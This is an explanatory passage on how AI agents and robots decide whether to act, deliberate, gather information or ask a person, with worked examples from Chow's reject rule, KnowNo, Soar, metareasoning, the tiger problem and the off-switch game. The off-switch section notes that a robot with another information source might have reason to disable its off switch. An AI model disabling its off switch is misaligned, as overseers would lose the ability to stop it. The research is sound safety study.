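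### Disagreement among samples or models

A designer can also run the same model several times, or train several models, and count how often they choose the same action. If the model chooses to delete `backup_2023` in 11 of 20 runs and `backup_old` in the other 9, the choice looks close. As with output probabilities, answers that differ only in wording should be counted together. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and measures how evenly the runs are spread across the groups. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses a measure of this kind to decide whether a model should answer or abstain.

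Agreement can mislead because models make the same mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict, before starting work, whether an attempt at each task would succeed. The models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the researchers told the models to look for problems, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct. In both cases, an agent that treated agreement as permission to act would have gone wrong most of the time.

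The right option may also never appear among the samples. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) describes how this limits any method that chooses among sampled answers. If the right answer is among the samples for only 80% of questions, no selection method can include it for more than 80%. For example, if twenty runs split almost evenly between deleting one folder and deleting another, those two options look nearly tied, even if the user meant a third folder.

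Disagreement can also be harmless. Runs that split evenly between two identical copies show only that the agent has no reason to prefer either.

### The reject option

An agent can work out whether to pause once it has a reasonable estimate of the probability that its favourite action is right. Engineers faced this problem early in pattern recognition, where a machine reading handwritten digits could either name a digit or reject the image and leave it to a person. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for rejecting.

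Let p be the probability that the agent's favourite action is right. A mistake costs L, and a pause that settles the matter costs c. If the agent acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it pauses, it pays c and then acts correctly. Pausing is cheaper when c < (1 − p)L. Dividing by L and rearranging gives the rule: pause when

p < 1 − c/L

At exactly 1 − c/L, acting and pausing are equally good. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the same rule for mistakes with a loss of 1, where the threshold is 1 − c.

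| Probability of being right, p | Cost of a mistake, L | Cost of a pause, c | Threshold | Expected cost of acting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Act |
| 0.95 | 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 5.00 | Pause |

The agent acts on the near-tie because a mistake there loses only twice as much as pausing. It pauses when its favourite option is 95% likely to be right, because a 5% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss five times as large as the loss from pausing.

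The expected loss from acting, (1 − p)L, is also the value of perfect information. In the backup folder example, this is the 48 points calculated earlier as the value of the user's answer. Chow's rule is therefore a special case of comparing that value with the loss from pausing.

When there are only two options, the favourite has at least a 50% chance of being right, so an agent should never pause if pausing is more than half as bad as a mistake. *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* (2019) describes the cases for pausing as a band around 50%. If a pause is 0.4 times as bad as a mistake, the agent pauses when the probability of the first option is between 40% and 60%. If it is 0.01 times as bad, the band runs from 1% to 99%.

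With more than two options, the confidence margin can differ greatly while the right decision about pausing stays the same. Suppose one agent divides its belief 50%, 49% and 1% among three options, and another gives 50% to one option and 10% to each of five others. Their margins are 1 and 40 percentage points. Each has a 50% chance of being wrong, so if all mistakes are equally bad, both should pause or neither should. A threshold set between these two margins would make only the first agent pause.

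Some mistakes do more harm than others. The general rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) is to choose the option with the smallest expected loss, or reject (decline to choose) if that loss is greater than the loss from rejecting. This can favour an option that is probably wrong. Suppose wrongly deleting `backup_old` carries a loss of 1,000, wrongly deleting `backup_2023` carries a loss of 100, and the agent is 70% sure that the user means `backup_old` rather than `backup_2023`. Deleting `backup_old` has an expected loss of 0.3 × 1,000 = 300, against 0.7 × 100 = 70 for `backup_2023`. If the agent had to delete one, it should delete `backup_2023`, but it should ask the user first if the loss from asking is less than 70.

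The rule is based on the assumption that the agent will choose correctly after pausing. If the agent would still be wrong with probability e, the expected loss from pausing is c + eL, and the threshold falls to 1 − e − c/L. In the table's high-stakes case, a 4% chance of still being wrong raises the expected loss from 1 to 5, which eliminates the advantage of pausing. A designer who can predict the possible answers to a particular question can instead have the agent decide whether to pause based on the value of asking it.

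The rule also assumes that p is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between mistakes and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. A language-model agent's errors can be large enough to make the rule choose wrongly. If a failed task costs 50 times as much as handing it to a person, the threshold is 98%. An agent that reports 99% and succeeds 22% of the time, like Gemini 3 Pro on the programming tasks, would go ahead, and its expected cost would be 39 times that of handing the task over.

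### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

A designer can check the model's probabilities against cases with known answers rather than rely on them. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea in KnowNo, a system built on Google's language model PaLM-2L for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In one example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

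KnowNo first has the language model write four candidate plans, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave. It labels them A to D and adds option E for anything not on the list. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which plan is right. Each answer is a single letter, so its probability doesn't depend on the length of the plan's description.

KnowNo then sets a cut-off for those probabilities using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. The researchers collected 400 example scenarios, marked the right option in each, and recorded a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave that option.

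Suppose the robot should keep the right option 85% of the time. The method sorts the 400 scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position 341, which is 0.85 × 401 rounded up. If that score is 0.8, the cut-off is 0.2, and the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 20%. This works because the score of a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 401 possible ranks among the old scores. It is therefore no higher than the score in position 341 about 85% of the time, and in those cases the robot keeps the right option.

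If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. For example, it would choose the plastic bowl if the probabilities were 85% for that bowl and 10% for the metal one. If they were 55% and 30%, both options would remain, and the robot would ask the person to choose.

The success rate guaranteed by the basic calculation is an average over all the sets of examples the researchers might have collected. KnowNo uses a slightly stricter cut-off so that the guaranteed rate holds with 99% probability for the set they did collect. With 400 examples, the method has to calibrate for about 89% to guarantee 85% with that probability. For tasks with several steps, it scores each example by the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

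The guarantee holds even if the model is poorly calibrated or weak, but a worse model makes the robot ask for help more often. When the researchers replaced PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, the planner still reached its target but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. The guarantee does require that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the examples, that people answer correctly, that the text given to the model fully describes the surroundings, and that the robot can carry out the plan.

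A real robot arm used KnowNo to sort toy food by a person's partly hidden preferences. With a target success rate of 75%, KnowNo planned correctly in 76% of 50 trials, and the robot completed the task in 74%. It asked for help on 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. Without help, it completed the task in only 38% of trials. A simpler method, which added options in order of probability until their total passed a fixed level, needed help on 72% of steps to plan equally well. In an office kitchen with a target of 85%, KnowNo's plans were right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee in practice covered only the plan and the arm could still drop things.

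Ren and colleagues also tried replacing the model's probabilities with votes from 20 differently worded prompts. This often worked well, but it took 20 times the computation, and in some scenarios none of the 20 prompts produced the right option, so no cut-off could include it.

KnowNo's main weakness as a trigger for pausing is that it treats all failures as equally bad. The designer sets how often the robot may fail but not how serious each failure is, so putting a block on the wrong side of a bowl counts the same as putting metal in a microwave. The target is also an average across requests, so a robot can meet it by always succeeding on easy requests and often failing on hard ones. The robot may also ask about choices that don't matter. If a person asks for a soda and would accept either Coke or Sprite, both may pass the cut-off, and the robot will then ask which one to bring.

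### Robots that output movements directly

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements instead of choosing among written plans. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) explains that KnowNo doesn't carry over directly to these models because it needs a handful of distinct options to compare. The models instead produce long sequences of tokens that encode fine motor commands, and their errors often build up gradually as the arm drifts off course.

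A high probability on a robot model's action tokens does not reliably signal success. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, tested OpenVLA, a model that outputs seven action tokens per step, on 100 simulated task set-ups. Its confidence in its least certain token had an AUROC of 0.45 for spotting failures, slightly worse than chance. Training the model on the outcomes of its own attempts raised this to 0.73, but average task success fell from 58% to 55%. A small separate detector reading the unmodified model's internal features scored 0.64 without changing the robot's behaviour. The test was too small to show that retraining spots failures better than the detector, so the detector looks like the safer choice for now. *VLAConf* (2026) also estimates confidence from a frozen model's internal features. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, instead recalibrate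 the model's own confidence separately for each dimension of the movement and combine it across different wordings of the prompt.

Karli and colleagues trained a small classifier to use changes in uncertainty over a whole sequence of tokens to predict when the robot needed help. In failed attempts, it called for help on 47% of steps, compared with 12% for a conformal cut-off on a single measure of uncertainty. In successful attempts, where help was unnecessary, the figures were 5% and 3%. To train the classifier, people had to label every step by whether the movement was making progress, which the researchers acknowledge is subjective. When they trained it only on whether each attempt succeeded, it called for help on 10% of steps in failed attempts, no better than the cut-off, though it also gave fewer false alarms.

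Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, turn a robot's possible movements into a set of options. The robot draws ten possible movement sequences from its policy and uses a learned simulator to predict the result of each. A vision-language model describes each predicted result in a sentence, such as the arm putting a block in the right-hand hole. The system merges descriptions that mean the same thing, which removes false ties, and adds "none of the above" as an option. It then uses a conformal cut-off to select which options to keep. If only one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the user wants. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls, because further explanation would not make it capable of the task.

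Raw probabilities from the vision-language model were so overconfident that the cut-off had to let in too many options, and the robot asked for clarification too often. The researchers therefore made the model first list what the user might want and how likely each wish was, and then judge the movements against each wish. Suppose the user wants a block in the hole on the side of their "dominant hand", and all ten sampled movements go to the right. The plain method gives the right-hand hole a high probability. The revised method accounts for the chance that the user is left-handed by giving some probability to "none of the above". Having the model reason step by step before giving its probabilities worked badly, with clarification rates approaching 100%.

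On ambiguous instructions, asking raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over an uncalibrated version, which is only 3 more successes in 20 trials. A more striking comparison is with a robot that called for help whenever several trained policies disagreed. People had to intervene on 16% of steps with that robot when placing a cup, compared with 6% with this system. When inserting a block, the figures were 26% and 5%. Policies can disagree about how to grasp a cup even when all of them would succeed, because there are many good ways to do it. The figures slightly understate how much intervention the new system needed, since each question to the user counted as just one step.

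*CPNav* (2026) applies conformal prediction to robots searching unfamiliar buildings for an object, applying the cut-off to a vision-language model's scores for possible moves. Both systems keep KnowNo's central idea and still depend on examples that resemble the situations the robot will meet. Yuan and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the simulator and the written descriptions are right about what each movement will do.

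### Importance advising

In another line of research, agents receive help when action values are far apart. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had a trained agent teach a beginner to play Pac-Man and to drive an underpowered car up a hill. The teacher could suggest an action only a limited number of times. In "importance advising", it made a suggestion when the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values for the situation passed a threshold. This saved advice for situations where a mistake can end the game, such as when one move leads into a ghost, rather than using it when every move in the maze is worth about the same.

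In Pac-Man, when teacher and student were of the same kind, students learned slightly faster with importance advising than when they got all the advice at the start. The teacher had 1,000 suggestions to give, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. The researchers tried ten thresholds for each pair and reported the best, which gives importance advising some advantage over a method with nothing to tune. Students learned faster still when they announced each move in advance and the teacher gave advice only if the situation was important and the move was wrong.

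Jeffery Clouse had used the same spread of values in nearly the opposite way in 1996. He took it as a measure of a learner's confidence, and his learner asked for advice when the values were close together. Chow's rule explains both uses, because the expected loss from acting is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the loss it would cause. A small spread in a learner's half-formed estimates suggests that it may well choose wrongly, and a large spread in an expert's estimates shows that a wrong choice would be serious. Correcting announced mistakes in important situations uses both pieces of information, which probably explains why it worked best.

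A large spread between the best and worst options doesn't rule out a near-tie at the top. If three moves are worth 100, 99 and 0, the spread is 100 but the gap between the top two is 1. A competent player hesitating between those two risks losing only 1 point and should just pick one, while a beginner who might choose the third could lose 100 and needs advice. So the spread overstates the stakes for an agent that already knows which option to avoid.

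In Torrey and Taylor's set-up, the teacher watches every move until its suggestions run out, so the beginner never has to recognise that it needs help. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* points out that this is a serious drawback if the teacher is a person, because constant attention is tiring and defeats much of the purpose of automation. An agent that decides for itself when to pause spares people that work, but it has to judge the stakes from values it has only partly learned.

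## Thinking longer or looking at the world

An agent that has paused can think longer about what it already knows, or look at the world for something it doesn't know. The two can overlap. *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* describes a 1994 study of Tetris players, who sometimes moved a falling piece away from an obvious opening and then back again. The researchers argued that these moves make sense only as a way to improve what the player knows. Usually, though, it is clear which one an agent is doing, and software that does one well may not do the other at all.

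### The tie impasse in Soar

Soar, a framework for building agents, dates from the early 1980s. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, observes that many AI systems choose at random or get stuck when their knowledge doesn't settle a choice. A Soar agent instead treats the unsettled choice as a new problem and works on it before acting.

*Part V* of the Soar tutorial, on planning, illustrates this with a puzzle. An agent starts with an empty three-gallon jug and an empty five-gallon jug, and must end up with exactly one gallon in the smaller one. It can fill a jug, empty it, or pour water from one jug into the other. Soar's developers call these actions operators.

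1. Rules propose the operators that fit the situation. One rule proposes filling any jug that has room in it, so there are two candidates: fill the small jug or fill the large one.
2. Other rules can add preferences, for example that one candidate is better than another or that the agent should reject one. This program has no such rules.
3. A fixed procedure removes any candidates that the preferences rule out. If one candidate remains, Soar selects it. Here both remain and nothing separates them, which Soar registers as a "tie impasse".
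4. Soar creates a substate, a separate workspace that lists the tied candidates and links back to the original situation.
5. In the substate, Soar copies the state of the jugs, applies one candidate to the copy and rates the result, for example as a success if it reaches the goal. It then does the same for the other candidate if necessary.
6. Soar converts the ratings into preferences. Once these single out a candidate, Soar selects it and deletes the substate.
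7. A learning mechanism called chunking stores the result as a new rule. In a similar situation, that rule supplies the missing preference at step 2, so the same tie does not recur.

Thinking ahead helps in this puzzle. An agent that starts with the small jug can finish in four moves: fill it, pour it into the large jug, fill it again, and pour until the large jug is full, which leaves one gallon. Starting with the large jug takes at least six moves. Soar may not find the shorter route, because the pause ends as soon as it has enough preferences to choose. If it evaluates the large jug first and finds a solution, it can select that jug without evaluating the other.

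A single move seldom reaches the goal, so Soar usually can't rate the result immediately. It continues the puzzle inside the substate, where further ties lead to further substates. To prevent loops, the tutorial adds a rule that counts any return to an earlier state as a failure. The copies of the jugs must also be separate records, because if a copy only pointed to the original jug, filling it while looking ahead would change the agent's record of the real one.

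An earlier version of the program never paused. Its rules marked every proposed operator as "indifferent", and when all the remaining candidates have that mark, Soar picks one at random. Deleting the mark makes the agent stop at a tie. To make it plan, the programmer also has to add rules for copying the jugs, evaluating each candidate and recognising success. According to the tutorial, programmers should use the "indifferent" mark when they know that no option is better, not when nobody knows which is best. For example, the mark would let an agent pick between two identical copies of a folder at once, but a programmer would leave it off for two different backups so that the agent stops to think.

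Inside the substate, Soar could pause to work out which candidate to evaluate first, and then pause again to work out how to decide that. The tutorial avoids this by marking the evaluations as indifferent too, on the grounds that reasoning about their order is unlikely to be useful, so Soar starts with one of them.

A tie impasse arises when an agent has no preference between options, even if one is far better, so it differs from a near-tie. That makes it a more sensible trigger than closeness, but it doesn't depend on the stakes. For example, an agent with no rule for choosing between two brands of soup would create a substate to decide. Laird notes that, if someone writes the rules for it, a Soar agent can keep track of time in a substate and choose randomly if time is running out.

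A change in the world can also end the pause. In one of Laird's examples, an agent is deliberating over which block to move when a person takes away all the blocks but one. Only one operator still applies, so the agent selects it and stops deliberating. This is an advantage over agents that don't check their surroundings until they finish planning.

Chunking saves the agent from repeating its deliberation, but it also preserves mistakes. The Soar tutorial shows this with the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. In one position, the agent correctly worked out that sending a missionary across alone would fail. But the rule it stored left out "alone", so the agent also rejected the safe move of sending a missionary with a cannibal. The tutorial fixes this by changing the program so that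 the rule includes the missing condition.

In another version, the programmer gave the agent a rough guide that favoured positions with more people on the far bank. The guide sped up the search when chunking was off but made performance worse when it was on, because the agent turned the guide's occasional errors into lasting rules. According to Laird, Soar now avoids chunking when a decision rests on numerical preferences, and its developers have rebuilt chunking to prevent over-general rules.

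### The value of a computation

Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how an agent could decide whether further thought is worth the time. They treated each computation as an action that takes time and valued it like an observation, by how much it should improve the agent's final choice. Such reasoning about reasoning is called metareasoning.

An agent doesn't know the result of a computation until it has done the work, even though the result follows from what it already knows, so it has to estimate the probabilities of the results it might find. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, describe one source for such estimates, a statistical record of how much an algorithm has improved its answers over time on earlier problems.

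Suppose an agent has three plans for moving a website to a new server. It roughly estimates their values at 50, 48 and 20. It can simulate any plan in detail to get a better estimate, and each simulation takes time worth 1 point.

| Plan to simulate | Estimate now | Possible estimates afterwards | Expected improvement in the choice | After subtracting 1 for time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 51 or 49, equally likely | 0 | −1 |
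| B | 48 | 58 or 38, equally likely | 4 | 3 |
| C | 20 | 110 (10% chance) or 10 (90%) | 6 | 5 |

Simulating plan A is a waste of time, because A will stay ahead of B even if its estimate drops to 49. Simulating B has a 50% chance of revealing a plan 8 points better than A, so it is worth 4 points. Simulating C has a 10% chance of revealing a plan 60 points better, so it is worth 6 points.

The agent should therefore simulate C first, even though A and B are nearly tied. If C turns out to be worth 110, the agent should choose it and stop, since B can't get above 58. If C turns out to be worth 10, simulating B is still worth 4 points, so the agent should do that next. If each simulation took time worth 7 points, the agent should skip them all and pick A.

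The values in the table are calculated as if the agent had to act right after each simulation. Russell and Wefald used this shortcut because considering every possible sequence of computations can take longer than the computations themselves. The shortcut can undervalue a computation that is useful only when a second one follows it.

### The difficulty of deciding what to think about

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best way to divide limited thinking time can be an NP-hard problem. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the work growing explosively as the cases get larger, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

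One of their examples is a newspaper company that receives its orders at midnight and has until 5am to improve the routes of its delivery trucks in three cities. It knows how much money each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, its best schedule is to spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city, which saves 4. An extra hour can change the whole schedule, so the company can't find the best one by starting with whatever looks best and adding to it.

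Finding the best schedule is NP-hard even with this perfect foresight. Boddy and Dean had shown earlier that the problem becomes easy if each extra hour saves less than the hour before. Conitzer and Sandholm accept that returns to thinking tend to diminish, but point out that many algorithms need a setup phase during which nothing improves.

In another example, the best options are closer to tied. A robot can dig at one of three sites, or not dig and score 1. It has a 1 in 8 chance of finding gold worth 5 at the first site, a 1 in 2 chance of finding silver worth 3 at the second, and a 1 in 2 chance of finding copper worth 2 at the third. If it had to choose now, it would dig for silver, with an expected value of 1.5. Before choosing, it has 5 units of time for tests. The silver test takes 3 units and the others take 2 each. The silver and copper tests are always right, and the gold test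 is right 14 times out of 15.

The best plan is to test for silver first. If there is silver, the robot should test for gold, because copper could never beat a sure 3 points. If there is no silver, it should test for copper. This plan raises the robot's expected score from 1.5 to about 2.3. With three sites, the best plan is easy to find by trying all the possibilities, but the general problem is NP-hard, even if each option needs only one test and turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1.

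Conitzer and Sandholm's third example shows how the shortcut of judging each step alone can fail. A robot has reached the edge of a floor and knows that ahead of it is a staircase, a hole or a canyon, with equal probability. Descending a staircase scores 2, jumping a hole scores 1 and walking away scores 0. Any other combination destroys the robot, so it should walk away unless it is certain. It can check three things:

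- whether it is inside a building (a yes proves there is a staircase, and a no proves nothing)
- whether it hears a dropped object land (a yes rules out the canyon, and a no rules out the staircase)
- whether it can walk around the obstacle (a yes rules out the canyon, and a no proves nothing).

If the robot has time for only one check, it should find out whether it is in a building, because neither of the other checks could make it certain. If it has time for two, it should drop an object first. If it hears the object land, it should then check for a building, and otherwise it should try to walk around. This plan has an expected score of 5/12, compared with 1/3 for starting with either of the other checks. A robot that valued each check as if it were the last would never drop the object first, because that check is worth nothing on its own. The general version of this problem is PSPACE-hard,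 which most computer scientists believe is harder still.

These results rule out an efficient method that always finds the best allocation of thought, unless some widely held beliefs about computation are wrong. Conitzer and Sandholm suggest looking for approximations and easier special cases, and say they are not arguing against metareasoning. Their proofs assume a fixed time limit. They leave open the case where an agent can think for as long as it likes but loses some utility with each step, as in the website example. These limits matter little for an agent with a handful of options and checks, because it can try every order. An agent with hundreds of possible checks needs a rule of thumb, and the one-step calculation is a reasonable choice provided the designer watches for checks that are useful only in combination.

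### The tiger problem

Thinking longer doesn't help when the choice depends on a fact the agent can learn only by observing. Kaelbling et al. (1998) illustrate the choice between observing and acting with an agent facing two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. Opening the reward's door scores 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1. When the agent listens, it hears the tiger behind the correct door 85% of the time and behind the wrong door 15% of the time.

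At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening one at random is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. Suppose the agent listens and hears a growl on the left. The probability that the tiger is there rises to 85%, so opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. That is still worse than listening again, which loses 1 point.

Suppose the second growl also comes from the left. The chance of hearing two growls on the left is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 if the tiger is there and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 if it isn't. The probability that the tiger is on the left is therefore 0.7225/(0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 97%, and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7.

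| Growls heard | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Value of opening the right-hand door | Value of opening the left-hand door |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | −45 | −45 |
| One on the left | 85% | −6.5 | −83.5 |
| Two on the left | 97% | 6.7 | −96.7 |

After one growl, the two doors' expected scores differ by 77 points, but the agent should go on listening. An agent that paused only while the doors were nearly tied would listen once, open the door that looked better and lose 7.5 points on average, including the point for listening. A second growl, from the other side, would have returned the probability to 50%, so the first growl made one door more likely to be safe, but not safe enough to open.

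Kaelbling et al. found that the best long-run policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. On average, the agent listens about 2.7 times per round and then opens a door with an expected value of 6.7, for a net score of about 4. This policy is for a repeated game, where opening a door starts a new round and later rewards count for less. In a single round without discounting, waiting for a lead of three growls would be worthwhile.

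While playing, the agent only has to track the difference between the number of left and right growls, without calculating any probabilities, because every sequence with the same difference leads to the same belief. Less reliable hearing makes the pause longer. If the agent hears correctly only 65% of the time, it has to wait until one side leads by five growls.

In a worked solution on R-universe, a site that hosts software for the R programming language, each step counts for 25% less than the one before. Playing well from the start is worth 1.93 in total. Opening a door immediately and playing well from then on is worth about −43.6, so almost all the harm comes from the first, uninformed choice.

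### Planners that undervalue looking

The tiger problem is small enough to solve almost exactly, but larger problems of this kind quickly become intractable, so designers use approximations. A popular one is QMDP, which Littman and colleagues introduced in 1995. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains that it treats all uncertainty about the state as if it will disappear after a single step. For each action a, it calculates

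Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) · Q(s, a)

Here b(s) is the probability the agent assigns to state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in that state and then acting with full knowledge of the state. This is quick to compute because the planner doesn't predict what the agent might observe or how its belief might change.

In a single round of the tiger problem, QMDP values listening at −1 + 10 = 9 because it assumes that the agent will know where the tiger is by the next step. Opening a door is worth −45, so the agent correctly listens. But QMDP would add the same 10 points to any action that leaves the doors closed, even if the agent learned nothing from it.

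Now suppose the agent can also wait, which loses half a point and reveals nothing. QMDP values waiting at −0.5 + 10 = 9.5, so the agent prefers it to listening. At the next step its belief is still 50/50, so the calculation comes out the same. The agent waits forever, losing half a point each time, because QMDP values each action as if the agent will learn the answer right afterwards, whatever it does.

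*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) goes further, claiming that planners of this type never take informative actions that an agent with full knowledge would have no use for. That is too strong, because QMDP does listen in the original tiger problem, where listening is the least harmful action available. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) says more accurately that an agent using QMDP may become less uncertain, but only as a side effect of actions it chose for other reasons.

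The fault does little harm when an agent learns roughly the same amount whatever it does. *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* includes a simulated grid in which the agent gets a noisy reading of its position after every move. What the agent would learn was worth nearly the same for every move, so it could simply head for the goal. The fault causes trouble when the agent has to go out of its way to learn something, such as by walking away from a reward to read a signpost.

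Planners that allow for future observations can still gather too little information. POMCP, for example, simulates many possible futures and runs most of its simulations on the actions that seem promising. According to *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024), actions that gather information often get too few simulations because they delay the reward. The planner discovers their value only if a simulation goes on to use the information correctly.

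In the tiger problem, a simulation that listens once and then opens a door at random scores −46 on average, 1 point worse than opening a door at random immediately. Listening improves the score only in simulations that listen again when necessary and then open the door that the growls suggest is safe. With unlimited planning time, POMCP would find those sequences and estimate the value of listening correctly. With a short time limit, it may not, so an agent that has too little time to think can also gather too little information.

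## Asking a person

Sometimes only the user knows the deciding fact, so the agent has to ask, while allowing for the chance that the user is busy, careless or wrong.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would leave its off switch working if it is unsure whether an action would help the person it works for. The robot can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or presses the off switch. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the same model fits any agent that can hand a decision to a person.

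Suppose the robot expects U to be positive, so it would act if left to itself. A person who always judges correctly will stop it whenever U is actually negative, which avoids the loss. If the robot expects U to be negative, it would switch itself off, but the person will let it act whenever U is actually positive. The robot's gain from waiting is the average of these improvements, counting zero whenever the person makes the choice the robot would have made alone.

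This is the value of information again, with "act" and "don't act" as the two options. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the gain is s·φ(m/s) − |m|·Φ(−|m|/s), as in the earlier formula. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a more general version that also covers people who make mistakes:

gain = s² × (average slope) − |m| × (probability that the person overrules the robot)

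The slope is the rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises, averaged over the robot's belief. For someone who never errs, the probability of allowing the action jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0. The slope is then the height of the robot's bell curve at zero, φ(m/s)/s, and multiplying by s² gives the first term of the earlier formula. Such a person overrules the robot whenever U and m have opposite signs. This happens with probability Φ(−|m|/s), which gives the second term.

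As before, the gain for a fixed s is largest when the two options, here acting and not acting, look equally good. If the person never errs, waiting can't lower the expected score, however confident the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem that free information never hurts.

People make mistakes, so confidence matters. Suppose the action will either help or harm by 10 points. The table shows the gain from letting the person decide.

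| Chance that the person decides correctly | Robot is 50% sure of its own choice | Robot is 60% sure | Robot is 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 60% | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −4 |

Each entry is 10 times the difference between the person's chance of being right and the robot's. At an exact tie, even a person who is right only slightly more than half the time is worth consulting, as long as asking has no drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same with a model in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. Their example of someone not to consult is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car has the information it needs to act correctly, and the toddler would be a poor judge of when to press the off switch.

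Wängberg and colleagues let a person make different kinds of mistakes at different rates. The value of letting the person decide is then the expected benefit from the good actions they allow, minus the expected harm from the bad ones they allow. A person who approves every request therefore adds nothing, because the robot does what it would have done without asking. Wängberg and colleagues model a mistake as the choice of a rational person whose preferences are the reverse of the real ones. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that it is counterintuitive to model an irrational person as someone trying to minimise utility. The objection doesn't affect the arithmetic above, because a person with only two buttons can make a mistake only by pressing the wrong one.

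In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot less sure of everything, so that it would always defer for safety, made it less useful. The person got the most value when the robot's uncertainty matched its evidence, and the loss from exaggerating that uncertainty grew with the number of actions available. A robot that defers still has to pick an action to propose, and it will propose bad ones if it has no idea what the person wants.

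The game also makes the person the robot's only source of information. The researchers note that if the robot had another source, it might have a reason to disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

### Calculating the value of a question

In the off-switch game, the robot can ask only for permission, and it loses nothing by asking. A software agent can choose among many questions, each of which takes some of the user's time. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that lets a language-model agent compare these questions. Unlike KnowNo, which asks whenever several options pass a cut-off, the procedure accounts for how much a wrong choice would matter.

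1. The language model gives a probability to each thing the user might mean.
2. The agent calculates the expected value of its best action if it commits now.
3. The model proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
4. For each question, the model predicts how the user would reply under each possible meaning. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities from step 1 gives the chance of each reply.
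5. For each possible reply, the model revises its probabilities as if the user had given that reply, and the agent recalculates the value of its best action.
6. The agent averages these values over the possible replies. It then subtracts the value of committing now and the cost of the question.
7. If any question has a positive result, the agent asks the best one, updates its belief with the real answer and returns to step 2. Otherwise it commits. A limit on the number of questions ensures that the loop ends.

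In the example of the two backup folders, the agent initially assigns a 52% probability to `backup_2023` and 48% to `backup_old`, so committing now has an expected value of 52 points. Suppose each question subtracts 2 points. The model gives an 80% chance that a user who means `backup_old` would say yes to the laptop question below, and a 30% chance that a user who means `backup_2023` would.

| Question | Expected score after the reply | Improvement | Net value |
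|---|---|---|---|
| Do you mean `backup_2023` or `backup_old`? | 100 | 48 | 46 |
| Did you make it before you changed laptops? | 74.8 | 22.8 | 20.8 |
| May I delete the old backup? | 52 | 0 | −2 |

The chance that the user answers yes to the laptop question is 0.48 × 0.8 + 0.52 × 0.3 = 54%. A yes would raise the probability of `backup_old` to 71%, and a no would raise the probability of `backup_2023` to 79%, so the average score would be 0.54 × 71.1 + 0.46 × 79.1 = 74.8. Asking for permission is worthless because the user would say yes in either case. The agent therefore asks the first question. After the user answers, no further question is worth 2 points, so the agent deletes the folder the user named.

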